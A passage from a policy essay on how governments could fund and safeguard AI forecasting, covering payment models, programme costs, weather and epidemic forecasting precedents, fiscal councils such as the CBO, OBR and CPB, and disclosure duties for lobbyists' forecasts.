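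He concedes that markets have one advantage. People who push an agenda in a prediction market tend to lose money, and moving the price in a large market is expensive. A grant-funded system lacks this financial deterrent, which is especially important if the system posts its own forecasts into public arguments. The lack is more worrying still if the grants come from a government with a stake in the argument.

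### Four ways to pay

Public money could support AI forecasting in at least four ways. Unless the law provides otherwise, they would probably work like this:

| Form | Who picks the questions | Who sees the answers first | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| State-owned model | The agency that runs it | The agency's staff | Taxpayers |
| Purchase from several providers | The public body that signs the contracts | The providers, then the public body | Taxpayers |
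| Subsidised access | The civic group or council that receives the subsidy | That group and its provider | Taxpayers or donors |
| Open-source commons | Whoever runs the software | Whoever runs the software, or everybody if the runs are public | Volunteers, donors and whoever supplies the computing |

Most proposals for public AI concern general language models, so they apply to forecasting only by analogy. The best-known proposal for a state-owned model comes from the data scientist Nathan Sanders and the security expert Bruce Schneier, whom the Public AI Network (2024) credits with coining the phrase "public AI". In *How public AI can strengthen democracy*, Sanders, Schneier and Eisen (2024) call for an American federal agency to train AI models and offer them to everybody at a reasonable price. They compare its size to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which had 3,400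 staff and a budget of $1.65 billion in 2023. They want the public to control training decisions, such as which data to use and whose interests to protect, and expect that private companies would have to match the public model's price and standards. The essay *Public AI as an Alternative to Corporate AI* presents public AI as a counterbalance to corporate AI, not a replacement.

Switzerland has gone some way toward this. In September 2025 two of its federal universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, and its national supercomputing centre released Apertus, a language model with versions of 8 billion and 70 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). They trained it on a public supercomputer, using text in more than a thousand languages, and published the model, the training code and the methods for assembling the data. Researchers can therefore inspect how it was made in a way they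 can't with the leading commercial models. But Apertus was designed as a general model for others to build on, and its release doesn't show that it could forecast as well as Cassi's or Mantic's systems.

For forecasting alone, owning the model probably isn't worth the cost. Even Mantic, which outperformed every human in the summer Metaculus Cup, doesn't train its own frontier model. It specialises models from other laboratories, according to CNA's *AI startup Mantic raises $25 million for superhuman forecasting* (2026). A government could also rent models, while owning the questions, the forecasting program and the records. Public models have made more sense where companies neglected a need. Sweden built one because ChatGPT was poor at Nordic languages, and Taiwan spent more than $7 million on one to counter models from mainland China. In forecasting, companies are neglecting certain questions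 rather than the ability to forecast, and a government can pay for answers to those questions without training a model.

A government could buy forecasts from several private providers. Britain's recent contracts for other kinds of AI suggest what the terms might be. The Cabinet Office's *British AI to strengthen defence and cut government costs* describes the first contracts in a £180 million programme to buy AI from British companies, announced in December 2026. One company will receive £3.1 million for work that lets the Ministry of Defence switch between models from different suppliers without replacing the systems underneath, and another will receive £2 million to help government run AI more cheaply, according to LBC's *British AI firms handed first contracts in £180m government scheme*. Being able to switch would be just as valuable in forecasting, where the best provider may change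 every few months. But the companies keep the intellectual property they create, so a public forecasting contract on the same terms could pay for a better product that the provider then sells to developers. The public body would at least need the right to publish the questions, the forecasts and the reasons behind them.

Buying from several providers also lets residents see where the forecasts disagree. It improves accuracy more when the providers make different errors. By the averaging formula given earlier, combining three forecasts reduces the error variance by 53% if their errors have a correlation of 0.2, but by only 13% if the correlation is 0.8. Three companies that rent the same underlying model may be closer to 0.8, so the contract should require them to disclose which models they use.

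Subsidised access lets the people who need the answers choose the questions. At $8 a forecast, a $500 credit would give a tenants' group or a small council 62 forecasts, and no ministry would have to approve the questions. Technology companies now offer some of the money for projects of this sort. Vota's *Apply Now* (2026) describes a $30 million Google.org fund for non-profits and universities that work with governments on AI, including forecasting for crises. Recipients get up to $3 million, plus credits for Google's cloud and models. According to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Top British AI expertise to help spark renewal of public services*, Meta has paid $1 million for AI specialists to build open-source tools for British public services, including one that would help councils decide which repairs to do first.

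This money is useful, but both companies also build data centres. A council that relies on one of them for its forecasts may hesitate to ask how the company's next project would affect household bills. The provider also sees every question, whoever pays. If a council asks how likely a developer is to walk away from a demand for $5 million toward a new substation, the developer would very much want to know that it asked. A subsidy scheme should require providers to keep such questions confidential until the council publishes them.

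The last option is to build an open-source forecaster that anybody can use, inspect and change. Tan, Vincent and colleagues (2025), in *If open source is to win, it must go public*, point out that free model files do most people little good, because running a large model takes expensive computers and skilled staff. They call such models "impure public goods" and compare them to a library where the books are free but there are so many that readers must hire a guide to find one. They therefore want public money to pay for running models as well as training them. They admit that this subsidy would also benefit companies that release open models, such as Meta.

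A commons offers some protection against a change of policy. The Public AI Network makes permanence one of its three requirements for public AI, alongside public access and public accountability. Britain's experience with Redbox, an AI tool for civil servants, shows why permanence matters. The government's AI unit closed Redbox in December 2025. The Department for Business and Trade had spent two years developing its version into something quite different and continued with that, as the department's *Global Supply Chains Intelligence Programme* mentions. Officials in departments that relied on the original had to find something else.

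### What $28,800 buys

The $8 that Astral Codex Ten reported paying for a forecast in July 2026 makes it possible to estimate the cost of a public programme. Suppose that the region considering a cap has 40 questions about bills, power cuts, jobs, water and so on. It has five options: no cap, a loose cap, a strict cap, a special tariff for data centres, and a rule that developers must supply their own power. It puts each question under each option to three providers and repeats this six times in the year before the vote:

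40 × 5 × 3 × 6 = 3,600 forecasts

3,600 × $8 = $28,800

This comes to 29 cents per household for 100,000 households. The annual budget that Sanders and colleagues use as a benchmark for a public AI agency would pay for more than 57,000 such programmes.

But the $28,800 leaves out most of the work. Forty questions under five options make 200 combinations, and each needs wording that the developer and the residents will both accept when it is time to judge the outcome. If that takes three hours per combination at $60 an hour, the wording costs $36,000. If somebody spends an hour checking the sources and reasoning of one forecast in ten, that adds $21,600 and brings the total to $86,400, three times the original figure. The hours are guesses, and the total still excludes any data the region has to buy and the public meetings where residents would choose the questions.

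Even so, the programme could easily be worth the money. Suppose the wrong decision would cost households $4 million a year, as in the earlier example. The $86,400 would then pay for itself within a year if forecasts raised the chance of the right decision by 2.2 percentage points. Nobody knows whether they would, and for some decisions they surely wouldn't.

A developer can still buy far more. The 3,600 forecasts are ordinary conditional forecasts, which can mislead residents if the condition is also evidence of something else, such as a strained grid. Making separate forecasts for a strained grid and a slack one doubles the number. Splitting by three such yes-or-no conditions multiplies it by eight, to 28,800 forecasts costing $230,400. A developer with a billion-dollar project could buy that larger set every week for a year for about $12 million, or 1.2% of the project's cost. It could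 also spend part of the money on private data or on testing its letters to residents.

A rich developer can always outspend the region, so public money can't remove this advantage, but it can make sure that residents have a decent forecast of their own. So far, extra computation has improved accuracy surprisingly little, so their forecast may not be much worse than the developer's.

### Weather and epidemics

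Weather forecasting is the most successful public forecasting service and the most encouraging analogy for publicly funded AI forecasting. Thirty-five countries support the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) and pay for most of its work. For decades it charged many users for its data, so taxpayers could fund its forecasts without being free to use them. In October 2025 it opened its whole catalogue of real-time forecasts under a licence that lets anybody reuse them, even for profit, although it can still charge for delivery.

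ECMWF has also adopted AI quickly. In February 2025 it began running an AI model alongside its traditional one, which simulates the physics of the atmosphere. It reported that the AI model was up to 20% better on some measures and used about a thousandth of the energy. America's National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) followed in December 2025 with three AI-based systems. One can produce a 16-day forecast with 0.3% of the computing the traditional model needs, though at launch it was worse at predicting hurricane strength.

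NOAA built that system by retraining GraphCast, a Google DeepMind model, and made its forecasts freely available. Google DeepMind had trained GraphCast on public data, ECMWF's reconstruction of decades of past weather. So public agencies and private companies can build on each other's work, at least in a field with excellent shared data.

Household bills are harder to forecast than the weather. Weather forecasters can compare thousands of predictions with measurements every day, and a forecast doesn't affect whether it rains. A region chooses a cap once, its effects take years to appear, and a published forecast may affect the choice.

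Epidemic forecasting is closer to this, because people who hear that infections will rise may stay at home and prove the forecast wrong. From April 2020, the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which a university laboratory ran with the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), collected weekly forecasts from dozens of teams in a standard format, published them, and combined them into a single forecast. The hub's researchers later found that the combined forecast of deaths was more consistently accurate than any single team's, and that about a third of the models did no better than a simple baseline. Errors were three to five times larger for forecasts twenty weeks ahead than for those one week ahead. Forecasts of reported cases often failed when the trend was about to turn, which is when the public most needed them.

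The hub is the nearest precedent for buying forecasts from several providers. Its most useful contributions were probably the standard format and the public scores, which showed whose forecasts to ignore. It also led to a more permanent national centre for epidemic forecasting, which the Biden administration announced in 2021 and the CDC opened the following year. But even a well-organised hub couldn't forecast far ahead. A region that buys five-year forecasts from three providers may not learn which is most trustworthy until after it has voted.

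### Government forecasting platforms

Governments have also paid people to forecast political events. This evidence is closer in subject, but most of the forecasters were human and most of the users were officials. *A Roadmap to Implementing Probabilistic Forecasting Methods* (Ciocca, Horowitz and Rosen, 2022) lists fourteen American programmes that began between 1994 and 2021. Eleven had ended by 2022, eight of them within four years of starting. One was a market in geopolitical events, which the military research agency DARPA closed the same year it opened, after a public outcry about betting on national security.

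Many of the others were research projects with a planned end, so closing them was not necessarily a failure, and some produced excellent research. In a programme that ran from 2010 to 2015, the team that later became Good Judgment beat the government's own classified prediction market by 25–30%. But Ciocca and colleagues found that some programmes advanced the science without a clear idea of who would use the forecasts, and made too little effort to reach them. Officials also found it difficult to tell what they were getting for the money, because better forecasts are harder to see than a new aircraft.

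The American platform most open to the public has closed too. It began as CSET-Foretell, later became INFER and ended up at RAND, as the forecaster Lennart Heim recalls in RAND's *Forecasting Like a Pro*. From 2024 to 2026, several thousand analysts, experts and members of the public used it to forecast geopolitics, technology and policy. Decision-makers supplied large questions, and the staff broke them into smaller ones. For example, they turned a question about whether Russia would invade a Baltic state into one about how quickly Russia could rebuild its armoured forces after the war in Ukraine. The charity Coefficient Giving partly funded the platform. RAND now advises clients on using forecasts from commercial platforms instead.

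Britain's forecasting platform, Cosmic Bazaar, opened in April 2020. Civil servants, diplomats, police officers and spies use it to forecast events such as a Chinese invasion of Taiwan or the extent of Arctic sea ice, according to The Economist's *How spooks are turning to superforecasting in the Cosmic Bazaar* (2021). Arc Digital's *Superforecasters in the Cosmic Bazaar* explains that they forecast anonymously, can debate on the site, and pay particular attention to long-range questions that the latest crisis would otherwise push aside. By February 2023 the platform had 2,000 forecasters from 41 departments and several allied countries, according to INFER (2023). That year Cosmic Bazaar, which was for officials, and INFER's platform, which was open to the public, asked their forecasters the same questions about biofuels, AI and the internet.

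Ciocca and colleagues consider Cosmic Bazaar a success, and it has clearly attracted users. It is less clear whether such platforms are more accurate than ordinary intelligence analysis. In 2018 two researchers, Stastny and Lehner, reported that the US intelligence community's prediction market was significantly more accurate than intelligence reports. The reports mostly expressed likelihood in words, so the researchers had readers estimate the probability that each report implied. *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is more accurate than intelligence reports* re-examined the data and found that the readers' own individual forecasts were as accurate as the market's. The readers' estimates of what the reports implied also closely followed their own opinions, so the study may have measured the accuracy of those opinions more than the accuracy of the reports.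 A government will need its analysts to give numerical probabilities if it wants to know whether AI forecasters outperform them.

Many organisations seem not to want probability forecasts. A former member of the Good Judgment Project writes in *Why I generally don't recommend internal prediction markets or forecasting tournaments* that few organisations have set up their own forecasting systems and that most of those have given up. He cites researchers who blame bureaucratic politics and decision-makers' lack of interest in probabilities. AI forecasters remove the need to recruit thousands of volunteers, but a minister may still not want to hear that her plan has a 30% chance of working.

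This could be a reason to give the forecasts to citizens, who have less to lose from such an answer than the minister does. No government has yet tested whether citizens would use them more than officials have.

### Objections to public provision

One objection is that free public forecasts would drive private forecasting companies out of business. This is a real danger if a government buys the forecasts that traders and insurers already buy. *What's important in AI for epistemics*, an essay on using AI to improve reasoning, sensibly suggests that funders work on problems that industry has no strong incentive to solve. A government following this rule would pay for forecasts about regional legislation and leave interest rates to the banks. Purchase contracts would also bring the companies new income, so a forecasting start-up might well lobby for public provision. That creates a different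 problem, because the start-up would prefer a programme that buys as many forecasts as possible.

Public systems may also be worse than private ones. Tan and colleagues report that in May 2025 people were downloading one of Meta's small open models about 6 million times a month, compared with 900,000 for a model from the non-profit group EleutherAI and 29,000 for OLMo 2, another non-profit model. Downloads measure popularity more than quality, but these figures suggest that being open and non-profit is not enough to attract users. Tan and colleagues respond to the broader charge that public technology projects are wasteful and easy to capture by noting that governments produced GPS, the internet and the Hubble telescope. Those are famous successes, however, and Sanders and colleagues acknowledge that the Webb telescope cost billions of dollars more than planned and arrived decades late. A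 government that rents its forecasters can limit the risk by testing providers on scored questions every year and replacing any that fall behind. It would be harder to replace a model the government had spent a billion dollars building.

A more troubling possibility is that official forecasts become propaganda. The government that pays for a forecast about the cap may already have promised the developer its permits. It could ask only about jobs, or publish only the forecasts it likes, and these would carry more authority than a minister's speech. Sanders and colleagues recognize the danger that each new administration will remake a public AI agency. They answer that democratic institutions acting in good faith should run it, but they don't say how to secure this. Whichever form a government chooses, a few rules would help. It could publish the list of questions before anybody knows the answers,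 let opponents add questions, and commit in advance to releasing every result. Fiscal councils and statistical offices have a long record that bears on whether a public body can keep to such rules under political pressure.

The objection most relevant to the purpose of public forecasting is that optimising actors can read the forecasts too. The developer gets the region's 3,600 forecasts for free and can combine them with its own. *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*, in The Straits Times, reports a similar worry among experts about countries such as Russia and China building better systems. For most policy questions, though, the developer gains little from a public forecast because it could easily have afforded to buy one, while residents gain a forecast they would not otherwise have had. Publishing therefore narrows the gap between them.

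The exception is a forecast about the residents themselves. If the region publishes the probability that each neighbourhood will turn against the project, the developer can use it to target its letters, while it gives residents almost no help in deciding about the cap. A public programme should forecast the effects of policies, not how particular people will respond to them. It should also release each round of forecasts to everyone at the same time, as statistical offices do with inflation figures, because an official or contractor who sees a forecast of electricity demand a day early can trade on it.

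## Have public forecasting bodies stayed independent?

Most public forecasting bodies have stayed independent, some for decades, but they all depend on politicians who sometimes want different figures. The evidence comes from fiscal councils and statistical agencies, which rely on human experts. It therefore applies to AI forecasters only by analogy, but it is the best long record of public bodies publishing figures that the government would rather not see.

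### Optimism in official budget forecasts

A finance ministry has a strong reason to make optimistic forecasts. If its forecast shows the deficit disappearing within three years, nobody has to raise taxes or cut spending now. *Over-optimism in Forecasts by Official Budget Agencies and Its Implications* (Frankel, 2011) compared official forecasts with outcomes in 33 countries, 26 of them European. On average the forecasts were too optimistic, and the bias was larger for years further ahead.

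| Years ahead | Budget balance too favourable by | Growth rate too high by |
|---|---|---|
| One | 0.2% of GDP | 0.4 percentage points |
| Two | 0.8% of GDP | 1.1 percentage points |
| Three | 1.5% of GDP | 1.8 percentage points |

An honest forecaster also makes larger errors at longer range, but should be too pessimistic about as often as too optimistic. American and British forecasts three years ahead were too favourable by about 3% of GDP, roughly the size of the average deficit, so both governments were in effect wrongly predicting, again and again, that the deficit would disappear. Some of the overall bias may be bad luck, because many of the European records run only from 2001 to 2009 and end in a financial crisis that independent forecasters also missed.

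Binding targets seem to make the problem worse. The European Union's Stability and Growth Pact told euro members to keep their deficits below 3% of GDP. Frankel found that two-year forecasts were about 0.9% of GDP more optimistic in countries under the pact, though he found no reliable difference one or three years ahead. Booms also affected these countries' forecasts more. When output was 1% above its trend, their two-year forecasts became about 0.5% of GDP more optimistic, compared with about 0.26% across the whole sample. He concludes that political leaders met their targets by adjusting their forecasts instead of their policies. A region could create the same temptation by tying a law to a forecast, for example by banning new data-centre connections whenever the forecast rise in bills exceeds 10%.

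Chile seems to have avoided overoptimistic budget forecasts. Since 2000, independent expert panels have estimated the long-run trends that determine whether a deficit counts as temporary, and Frankel credits them with keeping official forecasts realistic even in booms. He may be right, but official budget forecasts in Canada, New Zealand and South Africa were too pessimistic on average, so there are other ways to avoid optimism. The price of copper, Chile's main export, also rose from 2003 to 2008, which would have made almost any budget forecast look cautious.

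### Do fiscal councils reduce the bias?

There were 54 fiscal councils at the end of 2024, more than twice as many as in 2010, according to Alonso, Arroyo and colleagues' *Fiscal Council Dataset* (2025).

Beetsma, Debrun and colleagues (2018), in *Independent Fiscal Councils*, compared forecast errors in 27 EU countries with and without a council. In the raw data, forecasts of the budget balance before interest payments were less optimistic by about 0.7% of GDP where a council existed. But countries with councils differ from the rest in many ways, so they estimated an equation of this form:

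errorᵢₜ = μᵢ + δₜ + α × rulesᵢ,ₜ₋₁ + β × councilᵢ,ₜ₋₁ + other factors

The error is the forecast minus the outcome, so a positive error means the forecast was too optimistic. The term μᵢ accounts for whatever stays the same about country i, and δₜ accounts for whatever happened to every country in year t. "Rules" measures how strictly the law limits deficits. "Council" is 1 if the country had a council the year before and 0 otherwise, and β is the effect of having one.

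β was −0.34 (standard error 0.29) for optimism about growth and −0.74 (standard error 0.53) for optimism about the budget. Both estimates are negative, which would mean less optimism with a council, but neither is statistically distinguishable from zero. The result was a little stronger for the size of budget errors in either direction. A council seemed to reduce these by about 1.1% of GDP, or two-thirds of the average error, though this was significant only at the 10% level.

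Beetsma and colleagues suggest why a council might improve budget forecasts more than growth forecasts. Many organisations forecast growth, so a ministry looks foolish if its forecast is far from theirs, but the government has a near monopoly on detailed budget forecasts until a council challenges it.

The main difficulty is that well-governed countries are probably more likely to create councils. The country term corrects for this only if the quality of government doesn't change over time. A reforming finance minister might set up a council and also order her officials to stop exaggerating, and the estimate of the council's effect would include the effect of her order. To separate the two, researchers need a factor that leads a country to create a council but doesn't otherwise affect its forecasts. Beetsma and colleagues looked for one and couldn't find it. EU law should help, because it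 has pushed many governments into creating councils they might not have chosen, but there were too few cases to tell whether those councils worked as well as those that governments created by choice.

A newer study, *Does oversight pay off?* (Metz, Ulloa-Suárez and Valencia, 2026), is more favourable. It covers 55 European and Latin American countries, which created councils at different times between 1998 and 2019 or not at all. It compares how forecast errors changed after a country created a council with how they changed over the same years in countries without one. It found that errors in growth forecasts fell within two years, and errors in revenue and spending forecasts after four to five. The comparison assumes that errors in both groups would otherwise have changed in the same way. This may be wrong if governments tend to create councils just after a disastrous forecast, because their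 next forecasts would probably have been better anyway.

Fiscal councils probably improve budget forecasts, though slowly and by an uncertain amount. They may also pick up the bias they are meant to correct. Merola and Pérez (2013), in *Fiscal forecast errors*, found that deficit forecasts by the European Commission and the OECD had some of the same problems as those of the governments they covered. Governments know things about their own budgets that outsiders don't, so outside forecasters study official figures and can pick up their political bias along with the information. An AI forecaster that reads a ministry's press releases might do the same.

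### The Congressional Budget Office

The US Congress created the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) in 1974 so that it would not have to rely on the president's figures. The CBO forecasts the economy, projects the federal budget under existing law, and estimates how bills would change it, producing what Washington calls "scores". According to the CBO, one division forecasts the economy, and others use its projections to estimate spending and taxes. A score forecasts a bill's causal effect, so nobody can fully check it later, just as residents could not fully check a forecast of how a cap would affect what they pay.

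The leaders of both chambers of Congress choose the director of the Congressional Budget Office for a four-year term. A Democratic senator and a Republican speaker gave the current director, Phillip Swagel, his second term, which runs to 3 January 2027, according to ExecutiveGov's *Congress Extends Phillip Swagel's Term as Budget Office Director* (2023). Either chamber can remove the director by passing a resolution, so the four-year term protects the director less than it seems to.

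Research that Frankel cites found that the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) forecast growth, inflation and unemployment more accurately than the White House's budget office. But independence doesn't prevent large mistakes. In January 2001 the CBO projected ten-year budget surpluses at least as large as the nearly $5 trillion that the White House predicted that year. The White House's forecast helped it persuade Congress to cut taxes, and the outlook soon swung to a deficit of about the same size.

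The CBO came under heavy attack in the summer of 2025, while Congress debated President Trump's tax and spending bill. House Speaker Mike Johnson called it "notorious for getting it wrong", and Trump called it "very hostile", according to the Associated Press' *He's the budget scorekeeper for Congress. Lately, it's been a tough job* (2025). By September, the CBO was estimating that Trump's tariffs could reduce the deficit by $4 trillion over a decade, a favorable estimate that suggests the agency was not hostile to him.

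The pressure continued in November, when the House Budget Committee questioned Swagel at a hearing. Eight members sent further questions, which CBO answered in *Answers to Questions for the Record* (2026). On 15 January 2026 a member of the House introduced a resolution to remove Swagel. The index in GovInfo's *Congressional Budget Office* lists another proposal from the same day that apparently would have renamed the agency the "China Budget Office".

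Congress still increased the CBO's funding. In *Testimony on the Congressional Budget Office's Request for Appropriations*, Swagel asked for $75.8 million for 2026, up from about $70 million. The agency appears to have received $74.8 million, since Swagel's testimony the following year requested a 2% increase to $76.3 million. So far the attacks have been mostly talk. But Congress votes on the agency's funding every year, and the next director will know that this one was attacked.

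### Britain's Office for Budget Responsibility

Until 2010 the British Treasury made its own official forecasts, including the over-optimistic ones in Frankel's study. The government then handed the job to the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR). Its three-member Budget Responsibility Committee makes the judgements in the forecasts, with the help of about 55 staff. The OBR publishes five-year forecasts twice a year, checks the government's estimates of what its tax and welfare measures will cost, and judges whether the government is on course to meet its fiscal targets.

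The chancellor, Britain's finance minister, picks the members of the Office for Budget Responsibility's (OBR) committee, but Parliament's Treasury Committee must approve them and can veto their dismissal. Members serve at most two terms of up to five years each, according to HM Treasury's *Treasury launches recruitment campaign for Chair of the Office for Budget Responsibility*. Non-executive members report each year on whether the OBR acted with complete discretion, according to ABC Money's *Chancellor approves Jayne Almond and Ciaran Martin for OBR oversight board* (2026).

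A chancellor can still design policy around the forecast, because the OBR has to assume that the government will carry out its stated plans. For years, chancellors have planned to raise fuel duty with inflation, counted the revenue in the forecast, and then cancelled the rise when it came due. The OBR points this out, but it still has to include the revenue.

Until recently, a chancellor could also avoid having a forecast at all. On 23 September 2022, Kwasi Kwarteng announced tax cuts of about £45 billion a year in his mini-budget without a forecast, though the OBR had offered to prepare one. The pound fell to a record low against the dollar, government borrowing costs jumped, and the Bank of England had to buy government bonds to protect pension funds. Kwarteng lost his job three weeks later, and the prime minister, Liz Truss, announced her resignation within a month of the statement. The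 episode suggests that people notice when a trusted forecaster publishes nothing, but it can't show how much the missing forecast contributed to the reaction, because investors might have reacted badly to such large unfunded tax cuts even with one.

The next government responded with the Budget Responsibility Act 2024. Before announcing measures that cost at least 1% of GDP in a year, the Treasury must ask the OBR for an assessment, and if it doesn't, the OBR must produce one anyway. The act exempts temporary measures in an emergency. At 2022 prices the threshold was about £25 billion, which the mini-budget would easily have exceeded but many smaller tax cuts would not.

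The OBR's most recent crisis was its own fault. On 26 November 2025, people outside the OBR were able to open its forecast before Rachel Reeves, then chancellor, had given her Budget speech, and the forecast revealed many of her plans. The chairman, Richard Hughes, resigned within days. The Treasury Committee began an inquiry that December, prompted by these events and by existing complaints about the OBR's forecasts and supposed power (Treasury Committee, *The Office for Budget Responsibility*, 2026). Reeves nominated the economist Jonathan Haskel as the new chairman in June 2026 (LBC, *Jonathan Haskel chosen to be next head of UK fiscal watchdog*), and the committee approved him in July.

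In September 2026 the Treasury Committee rejected any fundamental change to the OBR's role or independence. The committee's *Don't shoot the messenger* argues that the OBR's forecasts have become so important because chancellors leave themselves very little room to meet their targets. If a chancellor plans to meet a target with £15 billion to spare, a modest change in the growth forecast can force her to raise taxes, and she will be tempted to blame the forecaster. The committee also wants a ten-year forecast that has no bearing on the fiscal rules. Frankel's results suggest that keeping this forecast separate from the rules is wise.

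The OBR has continued to publish bad news. Alongside John Healey's first Budget as chancellor in October 2026, it cut its forecast of growth in 2027 from 1.6% to 1%, as LBC's *UK growth forecast slashed to 1% for next year amid Iran war* (2026) reports. The cut is only mild evidence of independence, since the effects of the Iran war would have been hard to leave out.

### The Dutch CPB and the manifestos

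The CBO and OBR work mainly for legislators and ministers. The Netherlands Bureau for Economic Policy Analysis (CPB) is the clearest case of an official body that also makes forecasts for voters. It dates from 1945 and provides the forecasts that the Dutch government must use to prepare its budget. Frankel cites research which found that Dutch forecasts were realistic while those of other EU governments were too optimistic. The CPB is formally part of the economics ministry, so its independence depends more on custom and reputation than on law.

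Since 1986 the CPB has analysed party manifestos before parliamentary elections. Each participating party submits a detailed list of measures. The CPB asks for any missing details, because it cannot estimate the cost of a promise to invest in care until the party says how much it will spend. It then estimates how each plan would affect public finances, household incomes and employment, starting from the same economic forecast for every party. The parties see provisional results in confidence and can revise their plans before the CPB publishes the results for all parties together.

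This helps voters compare plans on the same assumptions, and a party can't easily promise lower taxes, better hospitals and a smaller deficit without showing where the money comes from. The CPB doesn't say which plan is best. A voter who cares more about poor pensioners than about the deficit can look up each plan's effects on both and decide for herself.

But the parties also shape their proposals to score well. In the CPB's analysis, long-run employment depends largely on how many people want to work, so cutting unemployment benefits tends to raise it. A party that needs a better employment figure can trim benefits or increase tax credits for workers. It has less reason to propose something whose effects the model captures poorly, such as better teaching whose benefits take thirty years to appear. The CPB also publishes catalogues of policy options with estimated effects, which parties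 can consult while writing their manifestos. Some of this is desirable, because it can lead a party to drop an expensive, useless measure. It is harmful when a party picks a measure for an effect that exists mainly in the model.

AI forecasters would make this much easier. A Dutch party can have busy economists assess its plans only a few times, whereas a developer can put hundreds of versions of its proposal to an AI forecaster. Suppose it tests 100 versions that would all have the same effect on household bills, and the forecaster's errors are independent with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. On average, the most favorable forecast will be about 2.5 standard deviations, or 7.5 percentage points, better than the true effect. At $8 each, the 100 forecasts cost $800. In practice, the developer would gain less, because the versions resemble one another and their errors would be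 correlated. The region can remove much of the remaining gain by having a different forecaster assess the final version, provided that the two forecasters don't make the same mistakes.

The CPB can't make parties take part or make voters care. In 2023 Geert Wilders's Party for Freedom won the most seats without having submitted its manifesto. The CPB carried out its most recent exercise before the October 2025 election, again with the parties that volunteered. A public AI forecaster could analyse the manifesto of a party that refused, but it would have to guess the missing details, and the party could reasonably object to the guesses.

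### A dismissal at the Bureau of Labor Statistics

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics is a more distant analogy because it measures employment rather than forecasting it, but it is the clearest example of what can happen to an official who publishes unwelcome figures. On 1 August 2025 the bureau reported weak job growth for July and cut its earlier figures for May and June by a combined 258,000 jobs. Within hours, Trump dismissed its commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, about a year and a half into her four-year term. He claimed without evidence that the figures were rigged.

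The Bureau of Labor Statistics revises its figures because some employers answer its survey late. Publishing the corrections is good practice, but it gave President Trump his excuse to fire the bureau's commissioner. He nominated E. J. Antoni, an economist at the conservative Heritage Foundation and a critic of the bureau, to replace her, then withdrew the nomination at the end of September.

Other statistical posts have changed hands quickly too. In January 2026 Stuart Levenbach became the third chief statistician of the United States under Trump, according to FedScoop's *White House taps a new chief statistician*. He is a marine ecologist by training and also oversees natural resources, energy and science at the White House budget office. None of this shows that anyone has altered a statistic. The bureau's staff, not its commissioner, compile the jobs figures, and changing them secretly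 would be hard. But a statistical agency is useful only if people trust its figures, and a dismissal can damage that trust even if the figures remain correct.

### Safeguards for an AI forecaster

These cases suggest that a fixed term protects a forecaster only if someone other than the person who dislikes the forecast controls dismissal. The president could dismiss McEntarfer during her fixed term, whereas a British chancellor would need the Treasury Committee's agreement. Appointments matter just as much, because a long term also protects a bad choice. The head of the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, serves for 15 years. In November 2026 the White House was trying to fill the post with the deputy director of its own budget office, whose spending freezes the auditors had repeatedly found unlawful. WFTV's *Trump's pick to lead watchdog says he's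 no 'stooge'* reports that he was nominated without the usual review by a commission that recommends candidates.

A fixed term would protect the director of a public AI forecaster but not the model. A ministry that dislikes the forecasts could leave the director in place, replace the model or change its instructions, and call this an upgrade, which it often would be. Better models appear every few months, so the office can't keep the same one for five years. It could, however, use the same model throughout each public decision, run the old and new versions on the same questions, and publish any differences.

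A protected budget would matter less for a public AI forecaster than for the CBO, where pay and benefits make up 85% of the budget request. The region's programme of 3,600 forecasts would cost about $86,400 with careful wording and checking, so a charity or a university could take over if the government stopped paying. The government would have more power over the data than over the funding. If the utility's list of firm connection requests stays secret, no amount of money will produce a good forecast of bills. The law that creates a public forecaster should therefore give it a right to the relevant official data, and perhaps to some private data. Many of the newer fiscal councils have a legal right to information for the same reason.

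The duty to publish carries over best to AI forecasting. The British act is a good model because the decision itself triggers the forecast, whether or not a minister wants one. A region could require a published forecast before it votes on any change to connection rules that would cost more than a set amount. An AI forecaster needs a stricter duty than the OBR does, since an official can run it fifty times in an afternoon and keep the most convenient answer. The office should log every run and publish the full log on the same day as the forecast. It should keep the file secure until then to avoid an accident like the OBR's in November 2025.

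An AI forecaster can also build a published record of its errors faster than a fiscal council, because it can answer thousands of short-range questions within months while a council produces a few forecasts a year. However, the record belongs to a particular version of the system, and it is weak evidence of how well that version makes the causal and long-range forecasts that residents most need. Metz and colleagues think councils improve budget forecasts through reputation, as governments learn over several years that somebody will expose a bad forecast. An AI model has no reputation to protect in that sense, but its vendor and the officials who run it do, so the published scores should carry their names. Given what happened to McEntarfer, the law should also say that routine corrections are not grounds for dismissal.

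Rival forecasts have probably helped to limit bias in official growth forecasts, and *Economic and fiscal outlook* (2026) compares the OBR's forecasts with those of outside forecasters. AI makes rival forecasts cheap to produce, so newspapers, universities and tenants' groups could all check the official forecast of bills. But a region that wants real competition has to release the data as well as the forecast.

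Human forecasters can also defend their work in public and take responsibility for it. Swagel answers hostile questions from Congress, and Hughes resigned over the leak. An AI forecaster can generate an explanation of its forecast, but it can't be held responsible for the forecast. A person has to sign the forecast, explain it at a public meeting, and refuse if a minister asks for another run.

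## What could lobbyists and regulated firms be made to disclose?

Companies and lobbyists will probably supply many of the forecasts that officials see, but they have no reason to publish every run they make, as a public forecaster can. The law could require them to disclose more. A few American regulators already demand the documentation behind any study a company submits, and at least one of these rules is more than forty years old.

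### Three duties

A disclosure law could contain up to three duties, each more intrusive than the one before.

A *documentation duty* would apply to any forecast submitted to government. If the developer tells the region that its data centres will raise household bills by 4%, it would have to publish the model, data and assumptions it used and name whoever paid for the forecast. A *full-record duty* would add any forecasts the developer made on the same question but kept to itself. If another run gave 9%, residents would see that too. A *lobbying-model duty* would cover predictions about officials. A developer that uses a model to predict which councillors will support the cap, and chooses its meetings accordingly, would have to report this.

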